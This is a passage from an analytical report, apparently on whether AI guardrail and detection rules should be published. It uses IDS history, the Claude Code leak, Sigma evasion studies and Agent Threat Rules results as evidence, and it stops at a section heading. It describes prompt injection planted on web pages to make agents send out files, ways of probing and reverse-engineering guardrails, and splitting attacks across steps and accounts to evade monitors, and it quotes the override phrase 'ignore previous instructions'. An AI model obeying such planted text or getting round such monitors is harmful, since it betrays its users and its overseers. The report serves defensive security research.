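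Cisco made more of these rules in 2015, when it created the Limited Ruleset. The new rules dealt almost exclusively with zero-day flaws, and even paying subscribers would be unable to read them, according to Snort's blog (2015), which promised that the vast majority of rules would still reach free users after 30 days. Cisco said it wanted to cover a new group of flaws and to make the subscription more valuable, since until then subscribers had paid mainly for earlier release. It had a good security reason to hide rules about unfixed flaws, but that doesn't explain why free users should never get the rules, even after the flaws are public and a fix is available.

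Victor Julien, a developer of the rival open IDS Suricata, wrote in *Suricata providing so_rules?* (2017) that compiling rules had "only limited value" for concealing how they detect an attack. But unlike TippingPoint's customers in 2007, Cisco's subscribers got a small number of hidden rules alongside thousands of readable ones. If an attacker read the hidden rules, the readable ones would still work as well as before.

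Through its Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws before it makes them public, so that they can write signatures in time. In 2012, after attackers had exploited new flaws in Internet Explorer and Java, some people blamed leaks from this programme. Errata Security's *ICYMI* (2012) repeated the rumour, then corrected it, explaining that Microsoft shares only flaws that it has already fixed and is about to make public. The post still said that any government's hackers would know whom to bribe, but gave no evidence that they had bribed anyone.

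The programme's main advantage over TippingPoint's filters is that its secrets don't have to last long. If a group has a 1% chance of leaking a secret in any given week, its chance of leaking it within 35 weeks is about 30%. Thirty-five weeks passed between TippingPoint's filter for an Internet Explorer flaw and Microsoft's fix. A company may have to wait a long time for another company to produce a fix, but it can choose whether to tell thousands of customers in the meantime.

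### Why guardrails are a different problem

An IDS signature often protects a flawed program until its users install a fix. After that, an attacker who gets past the signature still can't exploit the flaw, so publishing the signature becomes safer with time. Many guardrails for AI agents protect against weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix, such as prompt injection. If an organisation publishes a rule that matches a particular injection trick, the trick may work for years on other organisations' agents. Such a rule is somewhat like TippingPoint's filters, and waiting 30 days wouldn't make publishing it much safer.

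Signatures also have a clearer target, which Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues explain with two sets. *A* is all the sequences of traffic that successfully carry out a particular attack, and *S* is all the sequences that the signature matches. With a perfect signature, the two sets would be identical. A sequence in *A* but not in *S* is an attack the signature misses, and one in *S* but not in *A* is a false alarm, of the kind Stick produced in bulk.

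The researchers looked at how Snort and RealSecure detected attacks on a flaw in the Apache web server. Two of Snort's rules each matched a fragment of one known attack program, so they covered only a small part of *A*. RealSecure's rule checked for what triggered the flaw, a block of data with a declared size too large for the server to handle. That rule had a gap too, but it was much closer to a description of *A*. The rule's author could write it because the flaw was a definite mistake in a program, and anyone could test whether an attack worked by running it against the server.

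People don't agree on what belongs in *A* for a jailbreak classifier. A novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin in the same words, and two careful reviewers may disagree about whether an answer reveals too much. Publishing the classifier's policy can start a useful argument about where the line should be, but no test on a server will settle it.

Attackers also have more freedom when they write in ordinary language. Someone who alters an attack on Apache has to leave much of it unchanged or it will stop working, but an attacker can reword a request to a language model in an enormous number of ways without changing its meaning. If a rule about wording is published, attackers can read it and use one of the many phrasings it misses, and a defender who adds a rule for each one will always be behind. Snort's history is a better guide to agent firewalls than to rules about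 wording, especially when the firewall's rules cover actions that a thief can't avoid, such as the two in Project Quarry's example rule.

False alarms also cause different damage. Giovanni noted that organisations rarely let an IDS respond automatically, for fear of blocking their own traffic. Guardrails often do block automatically, so anyone who can put text in front of an agent might deliberately trigger a public rule to stop the agent's work. Guardrails that require a person's approval have the problem that Stick exposed, since a user who has dismissed 50 pointless warnings may approve the next one without reading it. The fix for Stick was to check whether a packet belonged to a real connection. The closest equivalent for an agent may be to check where text came from, which the harness can often identify even if the model can't.

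The benefits of sharing may also be smaller for agents. One Snort rule could protect thousands of organisations because they all ran the same web server with the same flaw. Agents differ more, since each organisation connects its own tools and decides what counts as normal. A rule against sending customer records to an outside address might catch theft at a hospital but block routine work at a delivery company. But many organisations build their agents on the same few models and coding assistants, so a rule that one organisation writes against an attack on those shared parts could still protect the others the same day.

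## Can attackers learn a hidden ruleset anyway?

Elastic publishes its detection rules partly because it expects attackers to get hold of them anyway. If it is right, secrecy mainly hides the rules from honest readers. Advocates of secrecy answer that learning a hidden ruleset takes time and exposes the attacker, even if some attackers eventually succeed.

An attacker can learn hidden rules by probing, which means sending test requests and watching which ones the guardrail blocks. They can also buy the same product, find a leaked copy or get help from an insider. Few attackers can do all of these, so hiding a rule may still hinder some attackers even if others know it.

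### Which attackers can use which route

A person who wants forbidden output from a chatbot is already one of its users. They send a request, see the answer or the refusal, and try again with different words.

Learning the rules is much harder for an attacker who plants text for an agent to read. Suppose they hide an instruction on a web page telling any agent that reads it to send a file to their server. If no file arrives, the guardrail may have blocked the request, the model may have ignored the instruction, or no agent may have visited the page. The attacker can't tell which, so they learn almost nothing about the rules from a failure.

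But they may be able to buy the guardrail their victim uses, or download it if it's free. They can then point their own agent at the page and watch what happens at every step. Their copy won't contain the victim's local values and exceptions, but it will usually have the same engine and generic rules.

| Attacker | Probing the victim's guardrail | Buying the same product | What usually stays hidden |
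|---|---|---|---|
| A user who wants forbidden output | Easy, since refusals are visible | Possible only if the owner sells or releases the classifier | The classifier's parameters and detailed policy |
| Someone who plants text for an agent | Nearly blind | Often possible | The victim's local values and exceptions |
| An employee or contractor | Possible, but rarely necessary | Rarely necessary | Rules outside their own access |

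A leak can help all of these people, as well as others who weren't looking for the rules.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The company had published a new version on npm, a public package registry, and had left a source map in it. A source map is a debugging file that links the compressed code a computer runs to the readable code programmers wrote. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the leak contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code.

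A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, announced the discovery on X. Within hours people had copied the code to several public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The faulty version disappeared from npm, and Notebookcheck reports that Anthropic tried to take action against the copies. But by early April, users of the code-hosting site GitHub had duplicated one of those copies 82,000 times.

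Anthropic called the release "a packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. An outside expert told Fortune (2026) that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. BeyondMachines mentions two similar accidents at the company, the exposure of an earlier Claude Code version in February 2025 and a leak of draft posts about an unreleased model five days before this release. An owner who needs a ruleset to stay secret for years should allow for mistakes like these.

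The leaked code was mostly for what surrounds the model: the tools, the handling of long sessions and the system that enforces permissions. It also revealed a defence that Anthropic had kept quiet about. Claude Code could add fake tool definitions to its requests to spoil the data of competitors who tried to train their own models on its output. This defence is much less effective once competitors know to look for it.

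The Claude Code source leak did not include the model's weights or training data. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium called the code "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation", but thought it gave meaningful insight into how the tool enforces permissions and resists abuse.

Within days of the leak, the security firm Adversa AI reported a critical flaw in how Claude Code enforced users' rules against particular commands. Researchers found it by examining the leaked code, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Supporters of publication can point out that customers had been relying on an enforcement engine with a serious fault, and learned about it only because Anthropic leaked the code by mistake. Opponents can reply that attackers could read the same code before anyone had warned those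 customers. The fault was in the engine, so a repair can remove it completely.

Some people were harmed, mostly because they wanted to see the code. The security company Zscaler found that criminals were offering fake copies of the leak that installed password-stealing software, according to The Hacker News. The outlet also reported that Anthropic itself seemed to have registered five packages under names found in the code to keep attackers from using them, after first describing the packages as an apparent trap for people who tried to build the code. People who installed Claude Code through npm during about three hours that night may also have received malware from a separate attack on Axios, a widely used package.

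Neither The Hacker News nor SecurityWeek describes a break-in that depended on reading the leaked permission system. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims rarely find out how an attacker prepared.

### Exceptions that people publish by accident

Individual users leak their own rules far more often. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command and the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the tool saves an allow rule in a settings file in the project's folder. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), the rule is sometimes a general pattern but often the full command, including any password in it.

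Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" file is meant to stay on the user's computer, but in November 2026 the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies in public GitHub repositories, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one password, key or other secret. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

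News reports focused on the passwords, but most of the other 103,000 copies presumably list commands that someone's agent may run without asking. These lists are exceptions to the rules, and owners have more reason to hide them than any other part of a ruleset. An attacker who plans to plant text in a particular project can check whether its owner has published such a list.

Apiiro and Anthropic disagree about whose fault this is. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the tool automatically sets Git, the program that tracks versions of a project, to ignore the file, so people must have added it by hand. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a change to the file listed Claude as a co-author, which Apiiro takes to mean that the agent often added the file itself. Cherny also recommended Claude Code's auto mode, which relies less on hand-written permission rules. He called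 it a "good catch" when a reader pointed out that auto mode could save sensitive commands too.

TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* had already reported in April 2026 that the security firm Lakera found the same file in 428 of roughly 46,500 npm packages. Of those files, 33 contained working credentials.

Deleting the file doesn't undo the leak, because Git keeps old versions and other people may have copied the project. Apiiro advises owners to change every exposed password before cleaning up the project. An owner can also withdraw an exposed exception, but has to notice the leak first. The usual scanning tools look for passwords and keys, so they may never flag a file that reveals only permissions.

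Insiders can learn the rules without a leak. Anthropic's settings reference lists separate files for a user, a shared project, a local copy of the project and the rules that an organisation deploys to its staff. Everyone who works on a shared project, including contractors, can normally read its rules and will remember some of them after leaving.

The agent may also be able to read the rules. In auto mode, Anthropic allows file reads without sending them to the classifier, because reading a file changes nothing. An agent misled by hidden instructions might therefore read the rules stored in its project. It would still have to send them to the attacker, which a firewall is much more likely to stop than the reading.

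### What a buyer gets

Claude Code's auto mode shows how much a customer can learn without a leak. A classifier reviews actions that the tool's standard rules haven't allowed, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Auto mode is the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. An attacker who subscribes therefore gets access to the same guardrail that many potential victims use.

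The attacker doesn't have to probe for the default rules either. Anthropic provides a command that prints them, and Willison posted the full output on his blog, so people without a subscription can read them too.

The printed rules don't describe any particular customer. According to Anthropic's documentation, each organisation sets its own list of trusted code repositories, storage buckets and web domains, and the classifier treats every other destination as a possible route for stolen data. In the defaults, the space for the organisation's name contains only "None configured". So an attacker with a subscription can find out how the classifier usually reacts when an agent sends a file to an unfamiliar address, but not which addresses a given hospital has marked as safe.

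Buying a copy also changes who can notice the testing. When a firewall runs entirely on the buyer's computer, nobody else can see the tests, just as nobody could see people taking apart TippingPoint's encrypted filters. Auto mode is different because its classifier is a Claude model, which runs on servers rather than on the customer's machine. Anthropic might notice an account that tests the classifier hundreds of times, but the eventual victim can't, because the tests never touch the victim's systems.

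A vendor that sells software to anyone who pays should therefore assume that some attackers know its generic rules.

### What monitoring does to probing

An attacker who can't buy or find a copy of the rules has to probe the live service. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) approximated the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for under $85 in fees and reported a "rule matching rate" above 0.92. But they never saw the real rules, and they scored the match on a multiple-choice test of values.

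Two guardrails could agree on nearly every question about ethics and still block different requests, so the 0.92 doesn't mean the researchers recovered 92% of the rules. Their other results suggest the copy was rougher than that score implies. On a set of jailbreak attempts, one moderation model gave ChatGPT a toxicity score of 0.025 and the copy 0.201 (lower is safer). Even a rough copy might be good enough to practise on. The $85 covers only the fees, and an attacker whose accounts keep getting closed would have other costs. Yao and colleagues recommend monitoring for suspicious patterns of requests and changing the guardrail's policies over time.

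An invented example shows how much monitoring can matter. Suppose an attacker needs 500 probes to map a hidden rule. The service has a 1% chance of catching each probe, and it permanently bans anyone it catches. The chance of going undetected for *n* probes is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 probes and 0.7% for 500, so an attacker working alone will almost certainly fail.

Attackers can share what they find, however. If 200 of them try independently, the chance that at least one lasts for 500 probes is 1 − (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰)²⁰⁰, or about 73%. The one who succeeds can then tell everyone else. Small changes in the quality of the monitoring make a very large difference to this figure:

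| Chance of catching each probe | One attacker lasts 500 probes | At least one of 200 attackers does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 8% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 73% |
| 2% | 0.004% | 0.8% |

Publishing the rules puts every attacker in the top row, because they can test offline. A service that hides its rules but doesn't watch for probing is in the top row too, except that attackers must first send 500 requests. Against attackers who have no other way to get the rules, the value of secrecy depends on how well the service monitors for probing.

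The example depends on several assumptions, and the number of probes is the easiest to get wrong. An attacker needs only five probes to find the length of a detection window between 1 and 32 steps. If each probe has a 1% chance of being detected, all five would go unnoticed 95% of the time. An attacker may need many thousands of probes to map a classifier that judges wording, and the map would still be rough.

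The example also leaves out attackers who continue from another account. With a 1% chance of being shut out at each probe, an attacker lasts 100 probes on average, so about five accounts would be enough to complete the 500 probes if attackers pool their partial results. If people can open new accounts freely, monitoring will protect a service much less than the table suggests.

Other assumptions make the defender look weaker than they might be. The example gives every probe the same chance of detection, but a real monitor can look at an account's whole history, and the hundredth strange request should look more suspicious than the first. The example also assumes that the rule never changes. By the time one of the 200 attackers gets through, the service will probably have caught nearly all the others, and it could use their probes to work out what they wanted and change the rule. In Swire's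 model, this kind of quick repair makes secrecy last longer.

All of this requires somebody to notice the probes and respond to them. If a guardrail only asks the user for permission, it may not count as monitoring. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, but a user in the habit of approving them is unlikely to report a strange one.

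Publishing the rules lets attackers test attacks in private, which could be very valuable to them because a defence can do well in its first tests and badly later. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences in the originally reported tests.

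Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could beat each defence. They followed Kerckhoffs in assuming that attackers know the design, and they gave the attackers plenty of computing power. They did not try to measure how much longer each defence would have lasted if its design had been secret. The experiments therefore can't settle whether designers should hide such defences, as an advocate of secrecy might conclude, or whether nobody should have trusted them in the first place, as an advocate of publication might.

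## What attackers and defenders gain from published rules

Publishing a ruleset reveals it to attackers who couldn't have learned it by probing, buying a copy or waiting for a leak, and to defenders who would never have tried to learn it. Advocates of publication and of secrecy disagree about which side gains more. Researchers have measured parts of each gain, mostly with rules that guard ordinary computers rather than AI agents.

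### Getting past public Sigma rules

Large organisations collect their computers' logs in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which checks the logs against detection rules and alerts an analyst to any match. Many organisations take rules from a large public collection written in Sigma, an open format that software can convert for the common SIEM products.

In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) tried to evade all 292 Sigma rules in the February 2021 collection that were meant to detect suspicious programs starting on Windows computers. They evaded 110 rules completely and 19 in part, or 44% of the total. They thought another 51 might be open to evasion, but lacked the software or the time to check. Twelve more didn't detect what they were intended to.

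These figures show how fragile the rules were, but not how much publication helped attackers, because the researchers didn't test private rules for comparison. An intruder who has never heard of Sigma can also evade a rule by accident, by typing a command in a slightly different form from the one the rule matches.

However, an intruder who has read the rules can plan around them. Suppose a break-in takes five steps, each watched by a separate rule that has a 44% chance of being evadable. The chance that all five rules are evadable is only 1.6% (0.44⁵). But if there are three ways to carry out each step, each with its own rule, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the three is evadable at any given step, and a 38% chance that some route through all five steps raises no alert. An intruder with the rules can look for that route in advance, while one without them has to guess, and a single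 wrong guess may raise an alert.

Looking for evasions also takes less work than it used to. Uetz and colleagues worked by hand, but *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) mentions a later tool, SPECTRA, that generates evasions automatically. Defenders can run such a tool on their own rules, though they may not be able to do much with the results. Uetz and colleagues considered it practically impossible to fix the evadable rules, because no fixed pattern can cover every variant of an attack. Sigma's contributors had, however, already repaired or removed some of the broken rules, and the researchers' feedback led to fixes for four more.

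Outside readers helped Sigma's users by finding fixable mistakes. They helped much less with the limits of pattern-matching itself, which an attacker would exploit.

### Combining public rules with private records

To catch the evasions, Uetz and colleagues built AMIDES, a program that looks for commands that resemble a rule without matching it. It trains a classifier to distinguish the text that Sigma rules search for from commands in the organisation's records of normal work. Before training, it splits both into terms and gives more weight to rare ones. The SIEM system still applies the ordinary rules, and the classifier raises extra alerts for commands that look more like a rule than like normal work.

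The researchers trained AMIDES on two weeks of records from a network with more than 50,000 users and tested it on another two weeks. It caught 358 of their 512 evasions (70%) and raised no false alerts on about 74 million harmless events. For 95% of the evasions it caught, its ten best guesses included the evaded rule. But the harmless events came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related applications, and involved only 266 different programs. Programmers' laptops would probably produce stranger commands and more false alerts.

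With AMIDES, an organisation can benefit from public rules without relying on them alone. An attacker can read the Sigma rules and the program's code, but can't reproduce the trained classifier exactly without the organisation's records. Those records serve partly as a secret key, which detection rules otherwise lack. They are weaker than a real key because much office work is predictable and an attacker could try to imitate it. The researchers thought this would be difficult for someone with only one attempt, but left the question for later work.

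The researchers also trained the same classifier on recorded attacks instead of the public rules, and it performed almost identically. An organisation that starts from the rules therefore doesn't have to stage hundreds of attacks on itself.

Others have used Sigma rules in ways the rule writers probably didn't plan. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) describes two language models trained on examples from 3,635 open rules to help analysts draft new ones. The smaller model was competitive with larger general-purpose models and can run without an internet connection. *RuleGenie* (2025) tested a tool for finding redundant rules on a set of 2,347 Sigma rules, 139 of which were redundant. Removing those would modestly reduce the number of rules that people have to maintain.

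### Attackers with full knowledge and attackers with none

For AI guardrails, the clearest measurements of what attackers gain come from tests where attackers knew much more than the rules. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that four earlier jailbreak detectors caught 38% to 83% of ordinary attacks, but only 0% to 28% when the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors. Their own detector did better, catching at least 76%.

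Publishing a ruleset would give an attacker only part of that very large gain, because the adversary also had the guarded model's parameters, which a firewall rule or written policy doesn't reveal. The result is most relevant to organisations that run an openly released model behind an openly released detector, since an attacker can download both.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested attackers who weren't told what defence they faced. Allowing them ten attempts instead of one raised their success rate by 8 to 40 percentage points. On one of the two models, most of that increase remained even when the attackers never saw a reply.

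The strongest defence let through 9.7% of single attempts on that model, but an attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 45% of the targets. If repeated attempts alone work this often, knowing the rules may help attackers less than advocates of secrecy fear, at least for jailbreaks in ordinary language. But these were simple defences on small open models, and nobody banned the attacker for failing. On a service that closes accounts after a few blocked requests, knowing the rules would help an attacker avoid wasting the few attempts available.

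### Agent Threat Rules and its published scores

Defenders can take up published rules quickly, as they have with Agent Threat Rules, the open format for agent rules. By May 2026 Microsoft was copying the rules every week into its Agent Governance Toolkit, and Cisco was running the full set in the part of AI Defense that scans skills (packaged instructions that teach an agent a task). Gen Digital, which owns Norton and Avast, had added a set of the rules to one of its products. According to Help Net Security, adopters add themselves to the project's list without the maintainer approving the entries first. FINOS's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)* lists individual rules as part of an AI governance framework for financial firms.

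New rules can reach these users quickly. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its software for building agents. Four days later, Microsoft's coding agent proposed four tests, written as if Agent Threat Rules could detect attacks that exploit those flaws. The Agent Threat Rules project released two new rules about two and a quarter hours later, but they matched only two of the tests.

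Agent Threat Rules also publishes its recall, the share of attacks in a test collection that its rules catch. It had 652 rules when it repeated most of its tests in June 2026, up from 444 in May.

| Collection | Attacks | Recall in May | Recall in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak (Nvidia's testing tool), jailbreaks collected from real use | 650 | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| garak, all types of attack | 3,475 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
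| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench | 1,020 | 1.3% to 5.0% | 2.1% to 6.0% |
| PromptBench and PromptInject | 4,360 | 0% | 0% |

Low scores on AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are expected, because these benchmarks mostly contain plain requests for harmful material, which a model should refuse and which these rules don't try to detect. PromptBench and PromptInject contain reworded attacks, so the zeros there show a gap in the rules.

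The gap exists because most of the rules match patterns of characters. The project's example rule looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", with or without the word "all", so it can miss the same instruction in different words. An author can add more patterns, but not one for every possible wording. The project added more than 200 rules between the two rounds of tests, but its recall on the wider garak collection didn't rise. Many of the new rules dealt with other threats, such as stolen data, so this result doesn't clearly show whether adding patterns helps.

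A rule's own tests don't reveal the problem either. Adam Lin, who maintains the project, told Help Net Security that every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests. Someone who writes both the pattern and the tests tends to test the wordings they already had in mind.

According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), classifiers are better at catching reworded attacks but raise many more false alarms on legitimate questions about attacks. A student asking how prompt injection works may use much the same words as someone attempting it.

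Patterns can also raise many false alarms. The project tested its rules on about 65,000 harmless samples. The default setting, which runs every rule except the retired ones, flagged about 9% of the samples. A stricter setting, which runs only the most mature rules, flagged about 0.24%. At those rates, an agent that reads 10,000 harmless texts a day would set off about 900 false alarms in the default setting and 24 in the stricter one.

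According to the project, the stricter setting catches fewer attacks, but its results table doesn't show how many fewer. A company that wants to block attacks automatically would need that figure most, because 900 wrongly blocked texts a day would make many agents useless. The table also lists a false-positive rate of 0.0% for most collections. These contain only attacks, so there was nothing harmless to flag and the true rate is undefined, as noted under the table.

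### What each side learns from a published gap

Agent Threat Rules argues that a standard "earns trust by publishing its worst figure", but its home page leads with 98.0% recall. An organisation that relied on this figure would expect to miss 20 of 1,000 attacks like those in the wider garak collection, but would actually miss about 615. Because the project publishes both recall figures, a careful customer can discover this beforehand and add protection that doesn't depend on an attack's wording. The project recommends sandboxes, human approval for the riskiest actions, and keeping credentials out of the agent's reach.

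Attackers gain less from the overall scores than from specifics. Anyone who knows that the rules are patterns can guess that rewording an attack will often work, and a score of 0% only confirms it. Agent Threat Rules' *Data, benchmarks, and honest limitations* says that the rules judge each event separately, so they can't connect steps that look harmless on their own. Customers need to know this to see why they might also want a tool like Quarry, but it also shows attackers that spreading an attack over several steps may help.

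The project also maintains a public list of evasion techniques, which had 64 entries in May. Readers report new ones publicly, including the text that got past the rule and why it worked. Each confirmed report becomes a test case and often leads to a better rule, but attackers can read the report before anyone improves the rule. Uetz and colleagues were more cautious, releasing AMIDES to everyone but sharing their 512 evasions only with researchers who ask.

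Defenders gain more from a reported gap the sooner someone fixes it, and in June Agent Threat Rules still had one maintainer. In a funding request on Manifund, Lin said he was paying for the work from his savings and wanted money for one or two more maintainers and an independent security audit. He disclosed in another request that he also founded PanGuard, a company building a commercial product on the rules. Microsoft and Cisco get the rules for free, but Lin may not be able to keep writing them.

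### Rules for writing safer code

Cisco has measured a different kind of benefit with Project CodeGuard, a public set of security rules for AI coding assistants. Bartlett, in *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer*, describes experiments in which two GPT-5 agents answered 2,717 requests for code. One agent could look up 22 of the rules before writing, and the other couldn't. Cisco then used static analysis to search the code for likely security flaws without running it.

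The analysis found 415 problems in the code from the agent without rules and 264, or 36% fewer, in the code from the agent with them. On prompts that Cisco designed to suit its rules, the number fell from 107 to 65. It fell proportionally more, from 66 to 27, on a smaller collection from the University of Notre Dame, so the improvement wasn't limited to Cisco's examples. Most of the code was clean even without the rules. In the largest collection, the share of answers with no problems rose only from 91.2% to 93.1%.

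CodeGuard's rules guide an assistant while it writes code. They don't inspect requests or block attackers, so the experiments are not evidence that published guardrails stop attacks. The scanner can also miss flaws or report ones that don't exist, and no security expert reviewed each answer.

The experiments are better evidence that written guidance can be worth sharing. Private copies of the rules would have helped Cisco's own agent just as much, but publishing them lets other companies' assistants use them too and does little to weaken Cisco's security. A program that handles database queries safely stays safe even if an attacker has read the rule the assistant followed when writing it. An attacker could still study the 22 rules for kinds of flaw they don't cover.

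### Do shared rules fail together?

Advocates of secrecy warn that organisations with the same rules will have the same gaps. The 12 broken Sigma rules are a small example. Organisations that relied on the same broken rule shared a blind spot, and the eventual repair was available to all of them. Uetz and colleagues say that organisations use Sigma widely, but they don't report how many ran the broken rules or whether an attacker ever benefited.

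Automatic updates make such failures spread faster. Recall on the first garak collection fell from 98.0% to 97.2% in June because the project retired a single rule, and every organisation that updated lost the same detections, about five of 650 attacks. That loss was minor, but if Lin made a serious mistake, or someone took over his account, Microsoft could copy a bad rule into its toolkit within days through its weekly updates. A company can reduce this risk by testing each update on its own agents before switching it on, but the delay gives up some of the speed that made the shared rules attractive.

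Keeping rules private doesn't guarantee variety, though. Commercial security products for ordinary computers tend to cover the same attack techniques and miss the same ones, partly because some techniques are hard to detect without many false alarms. Customers of different vendors may share gaps without knowing it, whereas two companies that both use Agent Threat Rules can at least find out that they share gaps.

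One attack could plausibly succeed at many organisations through the same gap in a shared rule, and the weekly updates show how. None of this evidence shows how often that has happened, so the size of the danger is unknown.

### Gains by kind of rule

Rules in plain language are harder for attackers to exploit than patterns. *AgentWatcher* (2026) lists rules that language models wrote for recognising prompt injection. One covers text from an untrusted source that explicitly commands the model to act outside its intended scope. An attacker learns almost nothing from this rule, because giving such a command is usually the point of the attack. Knowing how the monitor classifies borderline cases would be more useful, but the rule doesn't specify that. Another rule covers "excessive or irrelevant detail" that distracts the model. A friendly reader can easily see that this might also describe a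 lot of ordinary email.

Thresholds are more useful to defenders when they come with test results. With a different threshold, AMIDES could have caught 75% of the evasions instead of 70%, but only about one alert in ten would have been genuine. That means 26 more evasions caught for roughly 3,500 false alerts in two weeks. An organisation with plenty of analysts might accept this, but most others wouldn't.

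| Kind of rule | What attackers gain | What defenders gain | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | Little: they can skip attempts that would fail | A limit they can copy, and a chance to find routes around it | Mostly reasoning, such as the example of a bank's cap on transfers |
| Pattern rule | A lot: they can test attacks in private and plan around the weakest rules | A lot against known attacks, little against reworded ones | Uetz and colleagues evaded 44% of 292 rules; Agent Threat Rules caught 97% of attacks in one collection and none in two others |
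| Classifier threshold | Little alone, a lot with a copy of the classifier | A way to weigh missed attacks against false alarms, if test results come with it | AMIDES's results at two settings; the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested |
| Specification | Usually little, unless the text itself contains dangerous knowledge | Guidance they can reuse, and wording they can dispute | CodeGuard's 36% fall in findings, from rules that guide rather than block |

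Pattern rules are the only kind whose publication clearly helps both attackers and defenders a lot. Before publishing one, an owner should ask whether attackers already know the attack it describes, and whether anything else would stop an attacker who got past the rule.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested attacks on the same guardrail both with and without knowledge of its rules. Uetz and colleagues had the rules throughout, while Bayoumi and colleagues tested only attackers who lacked them. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary attacks with fully informed ones, but their informed attacker also had the model's parameters, so the comparison can't isolate the value of knowing the detector.

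With one more condition, Bayoumi and colleagues' method could test whether knowing the rules helps an attacker. They gave a language model ten attempts to attack each target. A second copy of the model could get the same targets and number of attempts, but with the guardrail's rules in its instructions. The researchers would compare how often each copy succeeded and how many blocked attempts it made first, since a defender could notice those.

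If the true success rates were 40% without the rules and 60% with them, about 100 targets in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 45% and 50% would take about 1,600 in each group. Testing on that scale would be expensive with human experts but much less expensive with automated attackers.

That would measure only the attackers' gain. To measure the defenders' gain, the researchers could give the rules to outside reviewers for a month, let the owner fix the problems they reported, and repeat both sets of attacks. They would also need a comparison guardrail with unpublished rules, whose owner spent the same month improving it without outside help. If informed attackers did worse against the reviewed guardrail than uninformed attackers did against the unpublished one, publication would have made the reviewed guardrail safer overall. The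 experiment would have to cover several kinds of rule, since a result for a list of patterns could easily be wrong for a classifier.

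## How to share default rules without exposing the systems behind them

An organisation can publish generic rules now, without waiting for that experiment, in a form that reveals little about its own systems. The makers of older security tools worked out most of the method. The organisation removes the values specific to its systems, writes new tests, checks what the remaining text reveals, and then decides who should get the rules and when.

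### Separating rules from local values

Snort's rules have to work on networks that their authors have never seen, so they use a variable such as `$HOME_NET` in place of the protected network's address. Each administrator defines the variable in a local configuration file, so the shared rule doesn't reveal the address. The configuration file that came with Snort in 2004, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The Default snort.conf File*, listed setting these variables as the first step and customising the rules as the fourth. Emerging Threats' *Understanding Signature Direction* gives an example rule for web requests from `$HOME_NET` to `$EXTERNAL_NET`, and notes that `$HOME_NET` can be defined differently on every installation.

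The separation fails if people share the wrong file. Cisco's *Variable sets*, a guide to the company's firewall software, warns that importing a policy overwrites the recipient's default variables with the imported ones. The exported file must therefore contain the sender's values, so an organisation that shares a whole policy instead of just the rules may reveal the layout of its network. The recipient's firewall may also end up set to protect the sender's addresses.

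Two security products may record the same event under different field names, so a rule written for one won't work on the other. SigmaHQ's *Processing Pipelines* explains that Sigma rules use one set of names, which a separate file called a processing pipeline translates. In one SigmaHQ example, the pipeline changes `CommandLine` to `command_line` for logs from Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool. The rule can be public while the pipeline, which shows what the organisation uses to collect its logs, stays private. SigmaHQ also publishes rules with placeholders, which get their final meaning only when someone converts or uses the rule. A placeholder could stand for a company's list of administrator accounts.

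The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free set of rules for firewalls that protect websites, also lets each site choose how strict to be. Its *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels, each of which adds rules to the one below. Level 1 should cause almost no false alarms, while level 4 flags a lot of legitimate traffic. A separate threshold determines how many matches it takes to block a request. Attackers can read the rules for every level without learning which level a particular site runs, but since there are only four, they could probably find out with a few test requests.

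Administrators deal with false alarms by writing exclusions, which switch off a rule completely or for one part of a site. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* tells them to keep these in separate files and never to edit the shared rules, because the next update would undo their edits. The project gives this advice for convenience, but following it also lets administrators send back improvements to the shared rules without revealing their exclusions.

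Some software depends too heavily on a company's internal systems to split this way. Cisco's system of AI agents for finding security flaws in code relies on the company's model gateway, issue tracker and private cloud. According to Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation*, the code would have run "in exactly one environment", so the company instead published about 130 requirements for building such a system.

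### Splitting the secret-read rule

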